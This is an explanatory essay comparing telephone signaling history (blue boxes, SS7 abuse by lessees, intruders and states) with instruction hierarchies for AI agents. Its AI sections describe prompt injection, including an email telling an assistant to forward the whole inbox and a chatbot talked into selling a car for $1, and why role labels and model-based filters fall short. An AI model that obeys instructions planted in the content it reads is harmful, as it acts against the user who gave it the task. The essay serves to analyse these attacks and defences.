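# Do privileged instruction channels for AI agents remove trust problems or move them?

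## What do telephone control signals and instructions to AI agents have in common?

An AI agent is a language model that reads material, calls software tools and takes actions for a user, such as sorting email, comparing hotel prices or repairing a program. Much of what it reads, including email, comes from strangers who have no right to direct it. The companies that build agents therefore give some sources of instructions more authority than others. The provider, which is the company that trains and serves the model, usually ranks highest. The operator, a business that deploys the model in its own product and writes instructions for it, ranks second, and the user ranks third. Text from a web page or an email should carry no authority.

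Privileged instructions to AI agents depend on a trusted channel, a path whose messages a machine obeys because of where they appear to come from. The telephone network has had one for about fifty years. Until the 1970s, the tones that controlled American long-distance calls travelled over the same lines as the callers' voices, so anyone who could imitate the tones could control the calls. Telephone companies then moved the control signals onto a separate network that callers could not reach. Imitating the tones stopped working, but control of the calls now depended on access to the separate network, and attackers later found ways to get it.

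Security writers often cite the early history of telephone control signals to explain why AI agents are easy to mislead. The later history bears on the harder question of whether giving instructions a privileged channel removes the problem of trust or changes who has to be trusted.

### Control tones on the voice line

In-band signaling sends control signals over the same path as the content they control. The Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T that ran most of American telephony, adopted it because its older method, signaling with direct current, worked only over fairly short distances and needed an electrical path from end to end. Many long-distance trunks (lines between switching offices) were too long or had no such path. Weaver and Newell explained in *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (1954) that a tone within the range of the human voice would work on any line good enough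 for speech and took up no extra bandwidth.

While a trunk was idle, the equipment at each end sent a steady tone down it. When a call needed the trunk, the near office cut the tone, and relays in the far office prepared for a connection. When the tone came back, the far office disconnected. The dialed digits went over the same path, either as pulses of that tone or, faster, as pairs of other tones. The *Bell System Technical Journal*'s *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (1978) describes the faster code, which used pairs from a set of six tones to represent the ten digits and a handful of control signals.

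Nearly all the signals that controlled long-distance switching were sounds that a telephone mouthpiece could pick up. The receiving equipment could measure a sound's pitch, strength and duration, but could not determine whether it came from another switching office or a caller.

The false signals that worried Bell's engineers were accidental. Ordinary speech sometimes contains a burst of energy at the signaling frequency, which could make a receiver cut off the call. Weaver and Newell's main protection was a "guard" circuit, which compared the energy at the signaling frequency with the energy in the rest of the voice band. Speech nearly always spreads across the band, so the guard kept the receiver from responding to it. They also tested receivers at five frequencies, most of them on about 20,000 calls each, and found that speech imitated the signal less often as the frequency rose. Bell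 therefore used 2,600 cycles per second on lines that could carry it. In one series of observations on circuits out of New York, Weaver and Newell traced 69 false signals. Speech caused 48 of them, mostly through vowels, circuit faults caused ten, and an adult whistling caused two.

The design considerations that Weaver and Newell list cover imitation of the signal by speech and by the telephone plant's own tones, but not by a caller who imitates it on purpose. The guard circuit gave no protection against such a caller, because a clean, steady tone with no other sound around it was what the receiver had to accept.

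### The blue box

The device that exploited this was the blue box, a small case with 12 or 13 pushbuttons that reproduced the network's tones. Gum and Oxford, in *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article for AT&T's own staff from about 1978, say that the company found the first one in 1961 and that it was named for its color. Flory (1990), in *The great blue box phone frauds*, explains why it saved money. The caller first placed a free or cheap long-distance call, then played the idle tone. The far end of the trunk reacted as though the call had finished and a new one was about to start, but the caller's local office received no such signal and left the line connected. Because the two ends were in different states, the caller could direct the trunk to another number while paying only for the original call, or nothing if that call was free.

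Bell had made the tones easy to learn. *Phreaking Politics in Modern America* (Bruggeman, 2026) describes a magazine advertisement that likened long-distance dialing to playing a tune, an educational film with the actual tone sequences on its soundtrack, and a technical journal article that came close to a step-by-step guide. As a monopoly, Bell had no competitors to hide this information from. Cheap transistors let people build devices that produced the tones, although some people needed no electronics. Joe Engressia, a blind student with perfect pitch, could whistle the idle tone. A toy whistle from a cereal box also produced it. Most accounts credit that discovery to John Draper, who took the name Captain Crunch from the cereal, but Bruggeman credits another hobbyist.

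*Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (Rosenbaum, 1971) introduced *Esquire* readers to phone phreaking. Two of those readers, Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak, raised about $6,000 by building and selling blue boxes before they founded Apple. By the mid-1970s, press reports suggested that tens of thousands of Americans had tried phreaking, though that figure is rough.

AT&T had no quick way to take the signals off the voice line, so it tried to make imitating them harder or riskier. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, says in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) that the company sometimes changed the tones, made them more complicated or tried to keep them secret. In the early 1960s it also began building equipment to detect fraud. It prosecuted offenders too, and Gum and Oxford count 160 arrests and 144 convictions for 1976 alone. By the time they wrote, 35 states had made it a crime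 to possess a toll fraud device.

Detection created its own privacy problem, because a company that looks for control signals in the voice path has to monitor the voice path. Gum and Oxford assured their colleagues that privacy was a prime consideration and that the first test units were fully automatic. But *News, Updates, and Events*, a page on the website for Phil Lapsley's history of phone hacking, *Exploding the Phone*, reports that this effort, an AT&T project named Greenstar, eventually tapped some 33 million calls. Even so, a 1978 newspaper article, *Captain Crunch’s secrets, or beating the phone system*, reported that the detection hardware did not yet monitor the whole network, and that people who used pay phones and kept their calls short were hard to catch.

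The blue box probably mattered less financially than its fame suggests. Gum and Oxford put Bell's annual loss from all toll fraud at about $27 million. Bell could prove only about $1 million a year from electronic devices, though Gum and Oxford thought the true figure might be many times greater. Much of the rest came from people who gave invalid credit card numbers or charged their calls to strangers, neither of which required a tone. Some hobbyists had also noticed that Bell's employees were easier to exploit than its equipment. Bruggeman quotes one who told a radio interviewer in 1973 that some of the best of them used no hardware and simply talked telephone company staff into doing things. So even at the height of in-band signaling, some attackers were already working through people with legitimate access, and moving the tones to another line would not stop them.

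### A separate network for the signals

The lasting remedy was common-channel signaling, in which one separate data link carries the control signals for many calls. Bell had tried a mechanical version between New York and Philadelphia in 1922, with 240 trunks. Flory notes that the company rejected the method in the 1950s as too costly and too difficult. That judgment was reasonable while switches were electromechanical. Computer-controlled switches made the method more affordable because two computers could exchange messages directly over a data link.

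The first link of the new American system went into service in May 1976, between switching offices in Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago. Preventing fraud was a minor reason for building it. The overview in the *Bell System Technical Journal* lists four limitations of the old tones: they were slow, could express very little, were open to interference, and required expensive equipment at both ends of every voice channel. It mentions vulnerability to fraud only briefly, under interference, and discusses speed much more. A call that crossed several links could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect, mostly because of signaling, and the engineers expected to cut that to about two seconds on long-distance calls once the system reached the local offices.

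They also expected the new channel to do far more than the old tones. It could carry the caller's number to a distant office, check a credit card against a database, and send instructions for rerouting traffic when part of the network was overloaded. It might also carry billing data. These were sensible additions, but they meant that a false message on the new channel could, in principle, do more than a false tone could.

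Bell planned to have about 80 percent of its long-distance trunks on the system by 1985. The international counterpart at the time, System No. 6, was almost identical. In the 1980s a successor, Signaling System No. 7 (SS7), became the standard.

On a trunk with common-channel signaling, a tone in the voice path is only a sound. In Schneier's words, "It didn't matter how much you whistled into your phone". Unlike better detection or harsher criminal penalties, this change meant the carrier no longer had to guess which sounds were genuine commands, because the network no longer took commands from the voice path.

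Schneier describes the split as one between the telephone and the switch, while the Bell papers place it between switching offices. The difference matters because callers still dialed, and their local office still acted on the digits. They lost the ability to address the rest of the network directly. Their local office now composed the signaling messages itself, so a caller could ask for a number and very little else.

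The change also took years, and in 1978 every undersea telephone cable still used an in-band system. Bruggeman gives several other reasons why the hobby faded, including steady prosecutions, the breakup of the Bell System and the attraction of home computers. The decline in blue boxing is therefore not a clean measure of what the new channel achieved. Better evidence is that the old attack could not work on a converted trunk, because tones sent over the voice channel no longer controlled it.

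### How instructions reach an AI agent

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates what token should come next. It adds that token to the sequence and repeats the calculation. An agent is such a model plus a harness, the software that assembles what the model reads and carries out its actions.

Suppose a company offers an email assistant. The harness begins the sequence with a system prompt, which holds instructions from the provider or the operator and has more authority than anything the user writes. It might tell the model to be brief and never to delete mail without asking. The harness then adds the user's request, perhaps for a summary of the morning's messages. The model produces text that calls the mailbox tool. The harness runs the tool, adds the messages to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The company's rules,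 the user's request and a dozen emails from strangers are now all in one sequence of tokens, and the model applies the same calculation to all of them.

The harness adds role labels to mark whether each stretch of text came from the system, the developer, the user or a tool. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text, and they have an effect only because providers train their models to give them weight. A label can also be misleading about provenance, the true origin of a piece of text. If a user copies a stranger's email into the conversation, the stranger's words appear under the user's label.

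Suppose one of the morning's emails contains a sentence asking the assistant to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. An assistant that works properly will report the request in its summary. If it forwards the inbox instead, it has followed a prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. This injection is indirect because the attacker only leaves text where the agent will read it. In a direct injection, the attacker types directly to the model and tries to exceed a user's authority. Schneier mentions a case in which someone tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a car for $1.

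The dealership's customer was trying to cheat the business that deployed the chatbot, whereas the email's sender is attacking the user, who only asked for a summary. Indirect injection more closely resembles the blue box, because the harmful signal arrives inside the content that the system exists to carry.

People occasionally make the same mistake. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, describes a chief executive who forwarded a fraudulent email to a secretary with a vague request to handle it. The executive wanted the secretary to check whether the email was genuine, but the secretary took the request as an order to do what the email demanded.

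### Schneier's comparison

In a May 2024 essay, Schneier compares language models to the telephone network. He argues that AT&T could block particular tricks but not the whole class of them, because voices and commands shared a path. He attributes many later security failures to the same cause, including SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects a name. Prompt injection is another example, since defenders can stop each attack once they know about it, but there will always be new ones. AT&T solved the problem by separating control from data, which Schneier says is impossible in a language model.

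His reason is that a language model is useful because the data affects what it does. He says that models "self-modify based on their input data", but this conflates training, which changes a model permanently, with reading something like an email, which only changes what the model writes next. His argument still holds once that is corrected. For example, if a user tells an agent to send the slides to everyone who asked for them, the agent has to find requests in other people's emails and act on them. It could not do this if the content of an email could never influence its actions. A telephone switch never had this difficulty, because nothing two people said to each other affected where their call should go.

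Schneier does not draw out another difference that seems at least as important. The old telephone signals formed a short, fixed list, so engineers could move all of them off the voice line. English has no such list of instructions, because whether a sentence is an instruction depends on who wrote it, to whom, and why the reader is seeing it.

CERT.at reaches a similar conclusion by comparing language models with databases. Programmers largely solved SQL injection with prepared statements, which send the database the fixed form of a query separately from whatever the user typed, so the typed text can't become a command. In December 2025 the Austrian team had seen no equivalent for language models. It dismisses quotation marks and similar dividers as an "in-band framing band-aid". That description also fits role labels, at least when the model hasn't been trained on them. Common-channel signaling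 carried commands on a separate line, whereas a role label marks text as a command on the same line as everything else.

The defenses that Schneier expected for AI also resemble AT&T's partial remedies: models that resist known attacks better, filters that screen the input, and limits on what an agent can reach. He points out that if the filter is itself a language model, an attacker can try to inject instructions into it. AT&T did not face this problem, because nobody could take over its fraud detectors by whistling.

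His "cannot" is less final than it sounds, since the same essay ends by predicting that a researcher will someday work out how to separate the two paths. It is best read as a claim about the language models of 2024 and how people used them then. The claim is also only about the model, and does not rule out software around the model enforcing some of the separation that the model lacks.

The more serious gap is in the telephone history, which Schneier ends with SS7's success. That serves his purpose of explaining why mixing data with commands is dangerous, but it doesn't show what to expect after the two are successfully separated. SS7 stopped callers from sending commands, but anyone with a connection to the signaling network still could. The essay doesn't cover how those parties used that access in the decades that followed.

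### Three possible outcomes

A privileged channel could turn out in three ways, and each should leave different traces.

| Outcome | What the telephone record would contain | What the record of AI agents would contain |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is removed | Callers can no longer command switches, and hardly anyone misuses the signaling network | Strangers' text no longer redirects agents, and hardly anyone misuses system prompts or other trusted inputs |
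| The risk shifts to whoever can reach the trusted channel | Harm continues at a similar level, through parties with access to the signaling network | Harm continues at a similar level, through parties who can write to the trusted inputs |
| The risk is partly reduced and partly shifted | Far fewer people can send false commands, but some of those who can do serious damage | Strangers succeed less often, while people with access to the trusted inputs become the better route |

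A count of attacks would not be enough to tell whether a privileged channel removes trust problems or moves them. People with blue boxes mostly stole telephone calls. If someone with access to a signaling network can do worse, a hundredfold drop in the number of possible attackers might still leave plenty of harm. The answer depends on how many parties can send a command that the system will obey, what such a command can do, and whether anyone outside the channel would notice a false one. This last question is easy to overlook. Blue box fraud left traces in AT&T's own records and lost the company money, so AT&T had both the means and the motive to look for it. That may not be true when the person harmed is a customer who cannot see the signaling network, or a user who cannot read the system prompt.

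On a converted telephone trunk, the old attack no longer worked, so any later abuse had to come through the new channel. For AI agents, role labels do not guarantee that the old attack will fail. An agent can still obey a stranger's email, while anyone who can edit its system prompt has a second way to attack it. If injections still succeed, that shows only that the separation is incomplete. Showing that risk has moved would require cases in which the false instruction came through the trusted channel.

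## Who gained access to the telephone signaling network, and what did they do with it?

When carriers began to adopt SS7 in the 1980s, many countries still had a single telephone company, often a government department. Few companies were on the signaling network, and they knew one another. A carrier that received a message could assume that another carrier had sent it for an ordinary reason, such as connecting a call, so SS7's designers did not require messages to carry proof of origin. A message included a return address for the reply, but nothing in it showed that the sender was entitled to use that address or had a legitimate reason for the request.

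*Mobile Telecommunications Security Landscape*, a report from the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, describes an "inherent trust model" which assumed that only companies needing access to the signaling network had it. The report concedes that "For many years, this trust assumption has not been correct". Tobias Engel, a German security researcher, also says in Scientific American that carriers relied mostly on trust to protect their systems.

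The assumption was probably sensible at first, when only a small number of companies could have sent a false message and each needed the others to complete its calls. But mobile phones made it much more dangerous. A landline sits at the end of one wire, so its local office always knows where to send a call. A mobile phone moves, sometimes to a country where its owner's carrier has no towers, and the home carrier then depends on foreign carriers to report where it is. Carriers also ask one another for a phone's location so they can route a call to the nearest tower, as WIRED explained in May 2017, and SS7 was designed to trust any such request. Schneier (2017) wrote in *Criminals are Now Exploiting SS7 Flaws to Hack Smartphone Two-Factor Authentication Systems* that "the network believes whatever you tell it".

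A false message could therefore reveal where someone was, or send that person's calls and texts to a stranger.

### How the membership grew

The number of companies on the network rose for several reasons that had little to do with security. Governments ended telephone monopolies, with the United States breaking up the Bell System in 1984 and most of the European Union opening its telephone markets to full competition in 1998. Each new carrier needed signaling links to its rivals so that its customers could call theirs.

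Roaming added many more connections. A mobile carrier typically connects to at least two carriers in each foreign country, and often many more, to keep roaming costs down and have a backup if one fails, according to *Finding You* (2023), a report by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that studies digital surveillance. The technology also became cheaper. SS7 messages originally travelled over dedicated circuits, but engineers published standards around the year 2000 for carrying them over internet protocols, so a company no longer needed specialized telephone lines to join.

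Most international signaling now crosses the IP Exchange, or IPX, a private network linking more than 750 mobile networks in 195 countries. A carrier or transit company can give other businesses access, although officially only mobile carriers may connect. Many of the businesses that seek access have legitimate reasons. Some send bulk text messages for banks and shops. Others sell mobile service without owning any towers, connect vehicles and electricity meters, or check for a client whether a phone number is still active. GSMA's list of participants includes roaming hubs, messaging aggregators and companies that manage carriers' firewalls.

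The IPX works as a hub, so a company that connects once can reach carriers worldwide with which it has no contract. This reach matters more than the number of members. Carriers originally accepted messages from partners they had chosen, but on the IPX they also receive messages from their partners' customers, and from those customers' customers, which they may never have heard of. By 2014 the *Washington Post* was writing of thousands of companies with access. *Research finds cellphone security flaws* (2014), HeraldNet's reprint of the *Post*'s story, reports that a single carrier in Congo or Kazakhstan is enough to attack networks in the United States or Europe.

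### Renting a carrier's address

Leasing a global title is the most publicly documented way for an outsider to join the SS7 network. A global title is a telephone number that serves as an address for a carrier's equipment on that network. A national regulator gives the carrier a block of numbers. The carrier assigns most of them to customers and keeps some for its own equipment, so that other networks know where to send signaling messages.

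A carrier can also rent out some of its addresses. The lessee exchanges messages with the rest of the world under the carrier's name, and may sublease some of the addresses. Citizen Lab puts the traditional price at $5,000 to $15,000 a month, although most lessors have taken their prices off their websites now that the business has a bad reputation. A lessee can rent addresses from several carriers in different countries at once, so a network that blocks one address may still receive the lessee's messages from another.

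Lessors argue that leasing lets small companies offer messaging or travel SIM cards when they lack the resources, or the local regulator's permission, to get their own number ranges. Some lessees surely do use leased addresses this way. But a receiving carrier cannot tell which addresses other carriers have leased, to whom, or whether the lessee has passed them on. GSMA, whose members include the lessors, accepts that leasing makes routing less transparent and has advised against it since 2023.

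Unlike a blue box user, someone who leases an address doesn't need to forge anything. The address is real, its owner has agreed to its use, and the message arrives by the proper route. The address correctly identifies the carrier responsible for the message, but the true author may be two or three contracts away. This matters for any trusted channel, because confirming the address would reveal very little about who made the request.

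### Demonstrations in 2014

Public evidence of abuse began to accumulate in 2014. *The Hidden Global Battlefield* (2022), a set of slides from Enea AdaptiveMobile Security, which sells protection against such attacks, describes a 2014 report from Ukraine as the world's first report of attacks over SS7 and attributes the attacks to Russian sources. In August 2014, the *Post* reported that several companies were selling governments systems that could find almost any mobile phone user in the world, and that dozens of countries had bought them.

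In December Engel and another German researcher, Karsten Nohl of Security Research Labs, separately showed that people with access to SS7 could do more than track a phone's location. From any distance, they could divert someone's incoming calls, listen to them, and pass them on without either party noticing. If they were also close enough to pick up the radio signal, they could decrypt calls and texts, because carriers would release the temporary encryption keys to another network on request. Both attacks used ordinary network functions that carriers had built to keep calls connected while people drove fast along a highway, or to let customers forward their calls.

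These were demonstrations and harmed nobody. Nohl decrypted a text message on the phone of a German politician, Thomas Jarzombek, who had agreed to take part. His tests covered more than 20 networks, including T-Mobile in the United States, and he told the *Post*, "Any network we have tested, it works". The researchers found no sign that anyone was selling call interception to governments on a large scale. They suspected that intelligence agencies had already discovered the same techniques, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Neither the *Post* nor Jordans (2014), who covered the story for the Associated Press, explains how the two men got access to the network.

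After the *Post*'s August article, several carriers began blocking the kind of location request it had described. By December, Engel and Nohl had found several other requests that also revealed a phone's location. Moving the signals to a separate network had ended this kind of chase over tones between carriers such as AT&T and their callers, but it began again between carriers and anyone with a connection to that network. A GSMA spokeswoman also told Jordans that the problem affected second- and third-generation networks but not the newer 4G standard. Attackers have since used Diameter, the 4G protocol, as well.

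### Thefts in 2017

The first widely accepted proof of harm came in January 2017, when criminals emptied the bank accounts of some customers of O2, a carrier in Germany. Finextra's *Hackers exploit SS7 telco flaw to raid German bank accounts* reports that they first used phishing messages to get the victims' user names, passwords, account details and phone numbers. German banks confirmed each transfer with a code sent by text message, so the thieves then used SS7 to redirect those texts to their own phones.

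O2 traced the attack to the network of a foreign carrier, which it did not name. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited SS7 flaws to empty Germans’ bank accounts* reports that the thieves had probably bought access. According to Schneier, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which broke the story, put the going price at about €1,000. Neither claim documents an actual purchase, so the case is firm evidence that access came through a foreign carrier but weaker evidence that the thieves paid for it.

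Neither the victims nor their banks had any dealings with that foreign carrier. The banks trusted that a text sent to a customer's number would reach the customer, so without choosing to, they also trusted every company whose messages O2 would accept. The weakness in the signaling network became a weakness in German banking because the banks' security depended on that network.

Nohl saw some good in the publicity. He told WIRED that this was the first evidence of SS7 abuse that nobody could ignore, since companies could play down spying but had to act when customers lost money. His remark also suggests a bias in the public record, because people notice missing savings but not someone tracking their phone's location. Theft may therefore be a large share of reported SS7 abuse even if it is a small share of all SS7 abuse.

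### Tracking phones through leased addresses

In December 2020, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the *Guardian* reported that private surveillance companies had leased access to the signaling network from carriers in Jersey and Guernsey, in the Channel Islands, and used it to locate phones in other countries. In one case, in 2018, Sheikha Latifa, a daughter of the ruler of Dubai, tried to escape by yacht. The day before armed men seized her at sea, somebody sent location requests for the captain's phone, some of them through the Channel Islands. His phone was registered in the United States. He was not a customer of the island carriers and could not have known that they had any power over his privacy.

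Three years later, *Finding You* suggested that this was common practice. Its figures come largely from Mobile Surveillance Monitor, a project that collects firewall records from carriers' networks. In the first half of 2023, about 171 networks in 100 countries sent targeted location requests to carriers in Africa. Requests from addresses belonging to Millicom in Chad and Celtel in the Democratic Republic of Congo far outnumbered the rest, and Citizen Lab thinks whoever used those addresses was probably collecting locations in bulk.

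The Swedish company Telenabler is a clearer example of leasing. It was still advertising global titles for rent in May 2023. Sweden's regulator had assigned it a block of 10,000 numbers, and firewalls detected four of them being used in attempts to locate phones, with the last attempt on June 29, 2023. Citizen Lab attributes the attempts to leased global titles, but the records do not identify the lessee or the people it was looking for.

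GSMA's report, citing the investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, links the Swiss company Fink Telecom to more than 100 global titles used in a range of attacks. In some of these attacks, in Southeast Asia and Israel, attackers diverted text messages to take over people's Telegram accounts. They exploited the same weakness as the German thieves, but to get private messages instead of money.

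The firewall data record attempts, and firewalls often block the attempts they recognize. The data also leave out carriers with no firewall, whose customers are the easiest to track. The figure of 171 networks therefore can't be used to estimate the number of victims. It does show how many carriers' names attackers could use, which is far more than a handful of rogue companies could explain.

### Carriers that act for a state

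In some countries, the police or security services connect directly to a carrier's network and can send location requests at home and abroad. Citizen Lab argues that such access may be harder to guard against than a foreign attack, because carriers tend to assume that messages from inside their own networks are genuine and may not screen them.

A state can also gain this access by owning a carrier. Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security owns the company that owns the Vietnamese carrier Gmobile. Between November 2022 and June 2023, firewalls at several African carriers detected surveillance attempts from five Gmobile addresses. Most of the attempts were aimed at locating people. No other Vietnamese network appeared in the data. Citizen Lab leaves open whether the ministry knew of the activity or permitted it, or whether someone did it despite the ministry's ownership. Cellusys, which makes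 the firewalls, has a product to sell, but the finding depends on addresses in traffic records, not on the company's opinion.

The *Guardian* had reported that the three largest Saudi carriers were sending large numbers of location requests about their own customers who were visiting the United States. *Finding You*, a Citizen Lab report, gives the counts for one American carrier. That carrier received 7,981,040 requests from October to December 2019, while 47,556 Saudi phones appeared on its network. On one November day for which there are hourly figures, the Saudi carriers located each phone about once every 11 minutes.

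American carriers normally block location requests from abroad, but the American network answered these because they came from the travelers' own Saudi carriers, and a home carrier has legitimate reasons to ask where its customers are. Normal operations don't explain why the carriers asked so often, however. Citizen Lab concludes that the tracking was probably state-sponsored, though it acknowledges that the purpose is not entirely clear.

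If so, these requests came from where they appeared to come from, and no one had leased, stolen or forged an address. Proof of origin, which SS7 is best known for lacking, would have made no difference, because the travelers needed protection from the carrier with the best claim to make such requests. Only the volume of requests revealed the tracking, and the American carrier was the only one able to measure it.

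### SilentAir

In November 2026, *The Enemy Within*, a report by the security company Enea, disclosed a spying operation that ran from hijacked equipment inside mobile carriers in at least six Asian countries. The attackers, whose operation Enea named SilentAir, had neither bought nor leased their access. Enea sells carriers firewalls meant to stop such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in alarming them, but it could see this traffic only because of those firewalls.

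SilentAir got home carriers to send victims' calls and texts to the hijacked equipment. Most of its targets were in Taiwan, and some of those elsewhere were senior political and government figures. According to The Hacker News' *SilentAir Hijacks Asian Telecom Networks to Intercept SMS 2FA Codes* (2026), Enea saw login codes reach the attackers immediately after some of the diversions took effect. The attackers presumably already had the victims' passwords, or a way around them, and wanted to get into their accounts. Enea did not report whether they succeeded, and it reported no comparable evidence that they listened to calls.

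SilentAir's activity differed from that of a typical surveillance company. Interception made up 18.3 percent of the attacks Enea attributed to SilentAir, against about 2.1 percent for the commercial firms in its earlier research. *Hacked Asian Telcos Used to Intercept Taiwanese Calls and Texts* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that much of the rest consisted of texts that never appear on the recipient's screen, sent mostly to Taiwanese phones at around midnight. Attacks came in bursts that could involve one person or several thousand in a month, then stopped for months. In a few cases, equipment in several countries was used together against the same important target, so Enea infers that one party controlled all of it.

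Enea is highly confident that SilentAir is a state-level group, but has only low confidence in a link to China. Enea infers the link from the group's focus on Taiwan, the absence of Chinese targets, working hours that match China's time zone, and lulls during Chinese holidays. This evidence is circumstantial, and a competent impostor could imitate most of it.

Enea's most important claim is that the attacks came from inside the carriers. The networks handled the diverted traffic in odd and inconsistent ways, which could mean either that an outsider was faking their addresses or that someone had taken over equipment inside them. Enea then observed equipment inside one carrier both sending and receiving attack messages, which an outsider faking an address would have struggled to do. The same equipment behaved just like SilentAir's sources in other networks. Enea therefore has direct evidence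 for one carrier and infers the rest from this similarity.

Enea's conclusion that attackers had compromised equipment inside the carrier seems to deserve moderate confidence. Enea is a vendor, and the two press accounts relay its findings without confirming them separately. The closest thing to an outside check is *The Trusted Carrier Was Also the Attack Source* (Wes, 2026), by an analyst at the small security firm AlphaHunt. Wes finds the reasoning sound and also has moderate confidence in the conclusion. His reservations are that Enea has not published the underlying traffic records, and that it recovered traces of unauthorized access but could not analyze the malicious program it believes was responsible. Enea also names no carriers, countries or victims, so outsiders cannot check its account with them.

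Separate evidence indicates that intruders can do this. IMDA's *Liminal Panda uses SIGweaver to target 4G Mobile Diameter protocols* (2026), an advisory from Singapore's telecommunications regulator, reports a January 2026 finding by CrowdStrike, another security vendor. The finding concerns a different group, Liminal Panda, and a tool that hides false signaling messages among a carrier's genuine ones. The tool can gather data about subscribers, including their locations, and it conceals the replies, so the carrier's own equipment records the interception as an error. CrowdStrike attributes the tool to the group with moderate confidence. Enea reports strong signs of Liminal Panda in at least five to ten carriers and suspects several dozen. Enea considers a connection with SilentAir possible but unproven, so the advisory makes its account more plausible without confirming it.

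A lessee can normally only send requests and read the answers, but an intruder who controls equipment inside a carrier may also be able to watch passing traffic. The intruder also leaves no contract or payment behind. The attack appears to come from the carrier, which may not know about it. The carrier's own customers could be targets too, but Enea couldn't see what SilentAir did to people on the hijacked networks because it could observe only the links between carriers.

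Enea told the carriers where it had found SilentAir's equipment, and reports that it has disrupted the group for now. Enea does not say in its report whether the carriers have removed the intruders.

### Routes into the signaling network

Who can keep the attacker out depends on the route the attacker used. A carrier that leases out an address can end the lease if it checks what the lessee is doing. A carrier with an intruder has to discover the intruder first. When a state controls the carrier and wants the surveillance, nobody in that country is likely to stop it, so the carriers that receive the messages have to block them.

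The categories overlap. Buying and leasing both mean paying for access, and the German thieves may well have paid someone who held a lease. Records show that a state owns Gmobile, but not who ordered the tracking. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* (2026) has since tied attack traffic to carriers' own signaling equipment, but this doesn't establish who was using it.

Misuse by insiders is the hardest to recognize. Citizen Lab raises the possibility that a carrier's employee could use its systems illegally. The employee's requests would come from the carrier's real equipment and address, so to a foreign network they would look the same as a lessee's or an intruder's. Most of the cases above were discovered through traffic between carriers, a method that could detect an insider's messages without revealing that an insider had sent them.

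| Route | Documented case | Who the victims or targets were | Who could have refused or removed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | Thefts from German bank accounts, 2017; the purchase is likely but not proven (Help Net Security) | Some of O2's customers in Germany | The foreign carrier, or whoever sold access to its network |
| Leased | Location requests from Telenabler's addresses, 2023 (Citizen Lab) | Phone users whom the records do not name | Telenabler, as lessor |
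| Broken into | SilentAir, disclosed in 2026 (Enea; moderate confidence from Wes) | Mostly people in Taiwan, and some officials elsewhere | The hijacked carriers, once they knew |
| Held by a state | Surveillance attempts from Gmobile, 2022–2023 (Citizen Lab) | Phone users in African countries | Gmobile, which a security ministry owns |
| Misused from inside | None of the cases above; Citizen Lab names it as a possibility | Potentially anyone the carrier's messages can reach | The insider's employer |

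## Why did later safeguards not restore trust between carriers?

Carriers could not simply block the addresses that sent false requests over the signaling network, because those addresses also sent genuine ones. A carrier that refused every message from a foreign partner would have cut off its own customers when they used that partner's network abroad. So the industry tried to filter out implausible messages, confirm which carrier had sent the rest, and restrict who could rent an address. These measures blocked many attacks, but each carrier still had to rely on companies it could not inspect.

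### Signaling firewalls

A signaling firewall filters messages at the edge of a carrier's network. SS7 messages carry no proof of origin, so the firewall has to check whether the sender could plausibly have an ordinary reason to make that request about the subscriber.

Some requests make sense only within a single carrier's network, and a firewall can refuse any that arrive from outside. Others should come only from the subscriber's home carrier. When a Swedish customer visits Spain, for example, the Spanish network can expect requests about her from her Swedish carrier, but it has no reason to answer a carrier in a third country. The hardest messages to judge are those a carrier properly sends about other carriers' customers, such as a report that a visitor's phone has just arrived. To check these, the firewall needs the phone's previous location, so that it can detect impossible moves,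 such as from Stockholm to Sydney in twenty minutes.

A carrier can install a firewall without changing SS7 or getting anyone else to cooperate, which is probably why firewalls spread further than more ambitious remedies. But a false message that fits the subscriber's real movements may still get through. The Saudi carriers' location requests looked ordinary individually, so a firewall could have caught them only if someone had set a limit on how often they could be sent. Travelers also depend on the firewall of whichever network they are visiting, since that network also has their location.

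*SS7*, an undated article by the trade body GSMA, dates these firewalls to the mid-2010s. Before then, carriers' security staff could see little of the SS7 traffic. In March 2017, a group advising the American telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), recommended firewalls, monitoring and filtering. Since 2022, GSMA has run a platform where carriers share attack patterns and details of known attackers. If several foreign addresses are used to target the same list of people in the same way, analysts can infer that the addresses belong to one campaign, and carriers can block them in real time.

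GSMA concludes that SS7 security is improving worldwide. That is plausible, but GSMA represents the carriers and gives no figure for how many of them run a well-maintained firewall. The attempts that Citizen Lab counted in 2023 don't show whether security is improving either, because an attacker may keep trying even when most carriers block the attempts.

### Diameter's unused protections

The move to 4G gave the industry a chance to start again with Diameter, which supported two standard ways of protecting internet traffic, IPsec and TLS. Both encrypt messages and let each end confirm the other's identity. The original Diameter standard, from 2003, required companies to use at least one of them.

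Most carriers left their links with other carriers unencrypted. Encryption works only if both ends set it up, so a carrier that wanted it had to persuade its partners and then manage keys with each of them. The extra work looked unnecessary because the links already ran over a private network, but much the same assumption had already failed with SS7.

IPsec and TLS would also have confirmed less than they seem to, because they protect a Diameter message only one hop at a time. If a message travels from a carrier in Kenya through two transit companies to a carrier in Germany, the German carrier can verify that it came from the second transit company, but must trust that company about everything earlier. The Diameter standard acknowledges this limit and describes such protection as acceptable only where there is no untrusted company in the middle. International roaming usually involves intermediaries,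 and a carrier may know little about them.

Carriers therefore fell back on firewalls for Diameter as well. They also had to keep answering SS7 messages about many of the same customers, because some of their partners supported only SS7.

### 5G gateways and the middlemen

The designers of 5G roaming assumed that the network between carriers might be hostile. Under their standard, each carrier places a security gateway at the edge of its network. The gateways prove their identities to each other with digital certificates, then encrypt what they exchange. If the carriers connect directly, no company between them can read or alter the messages.

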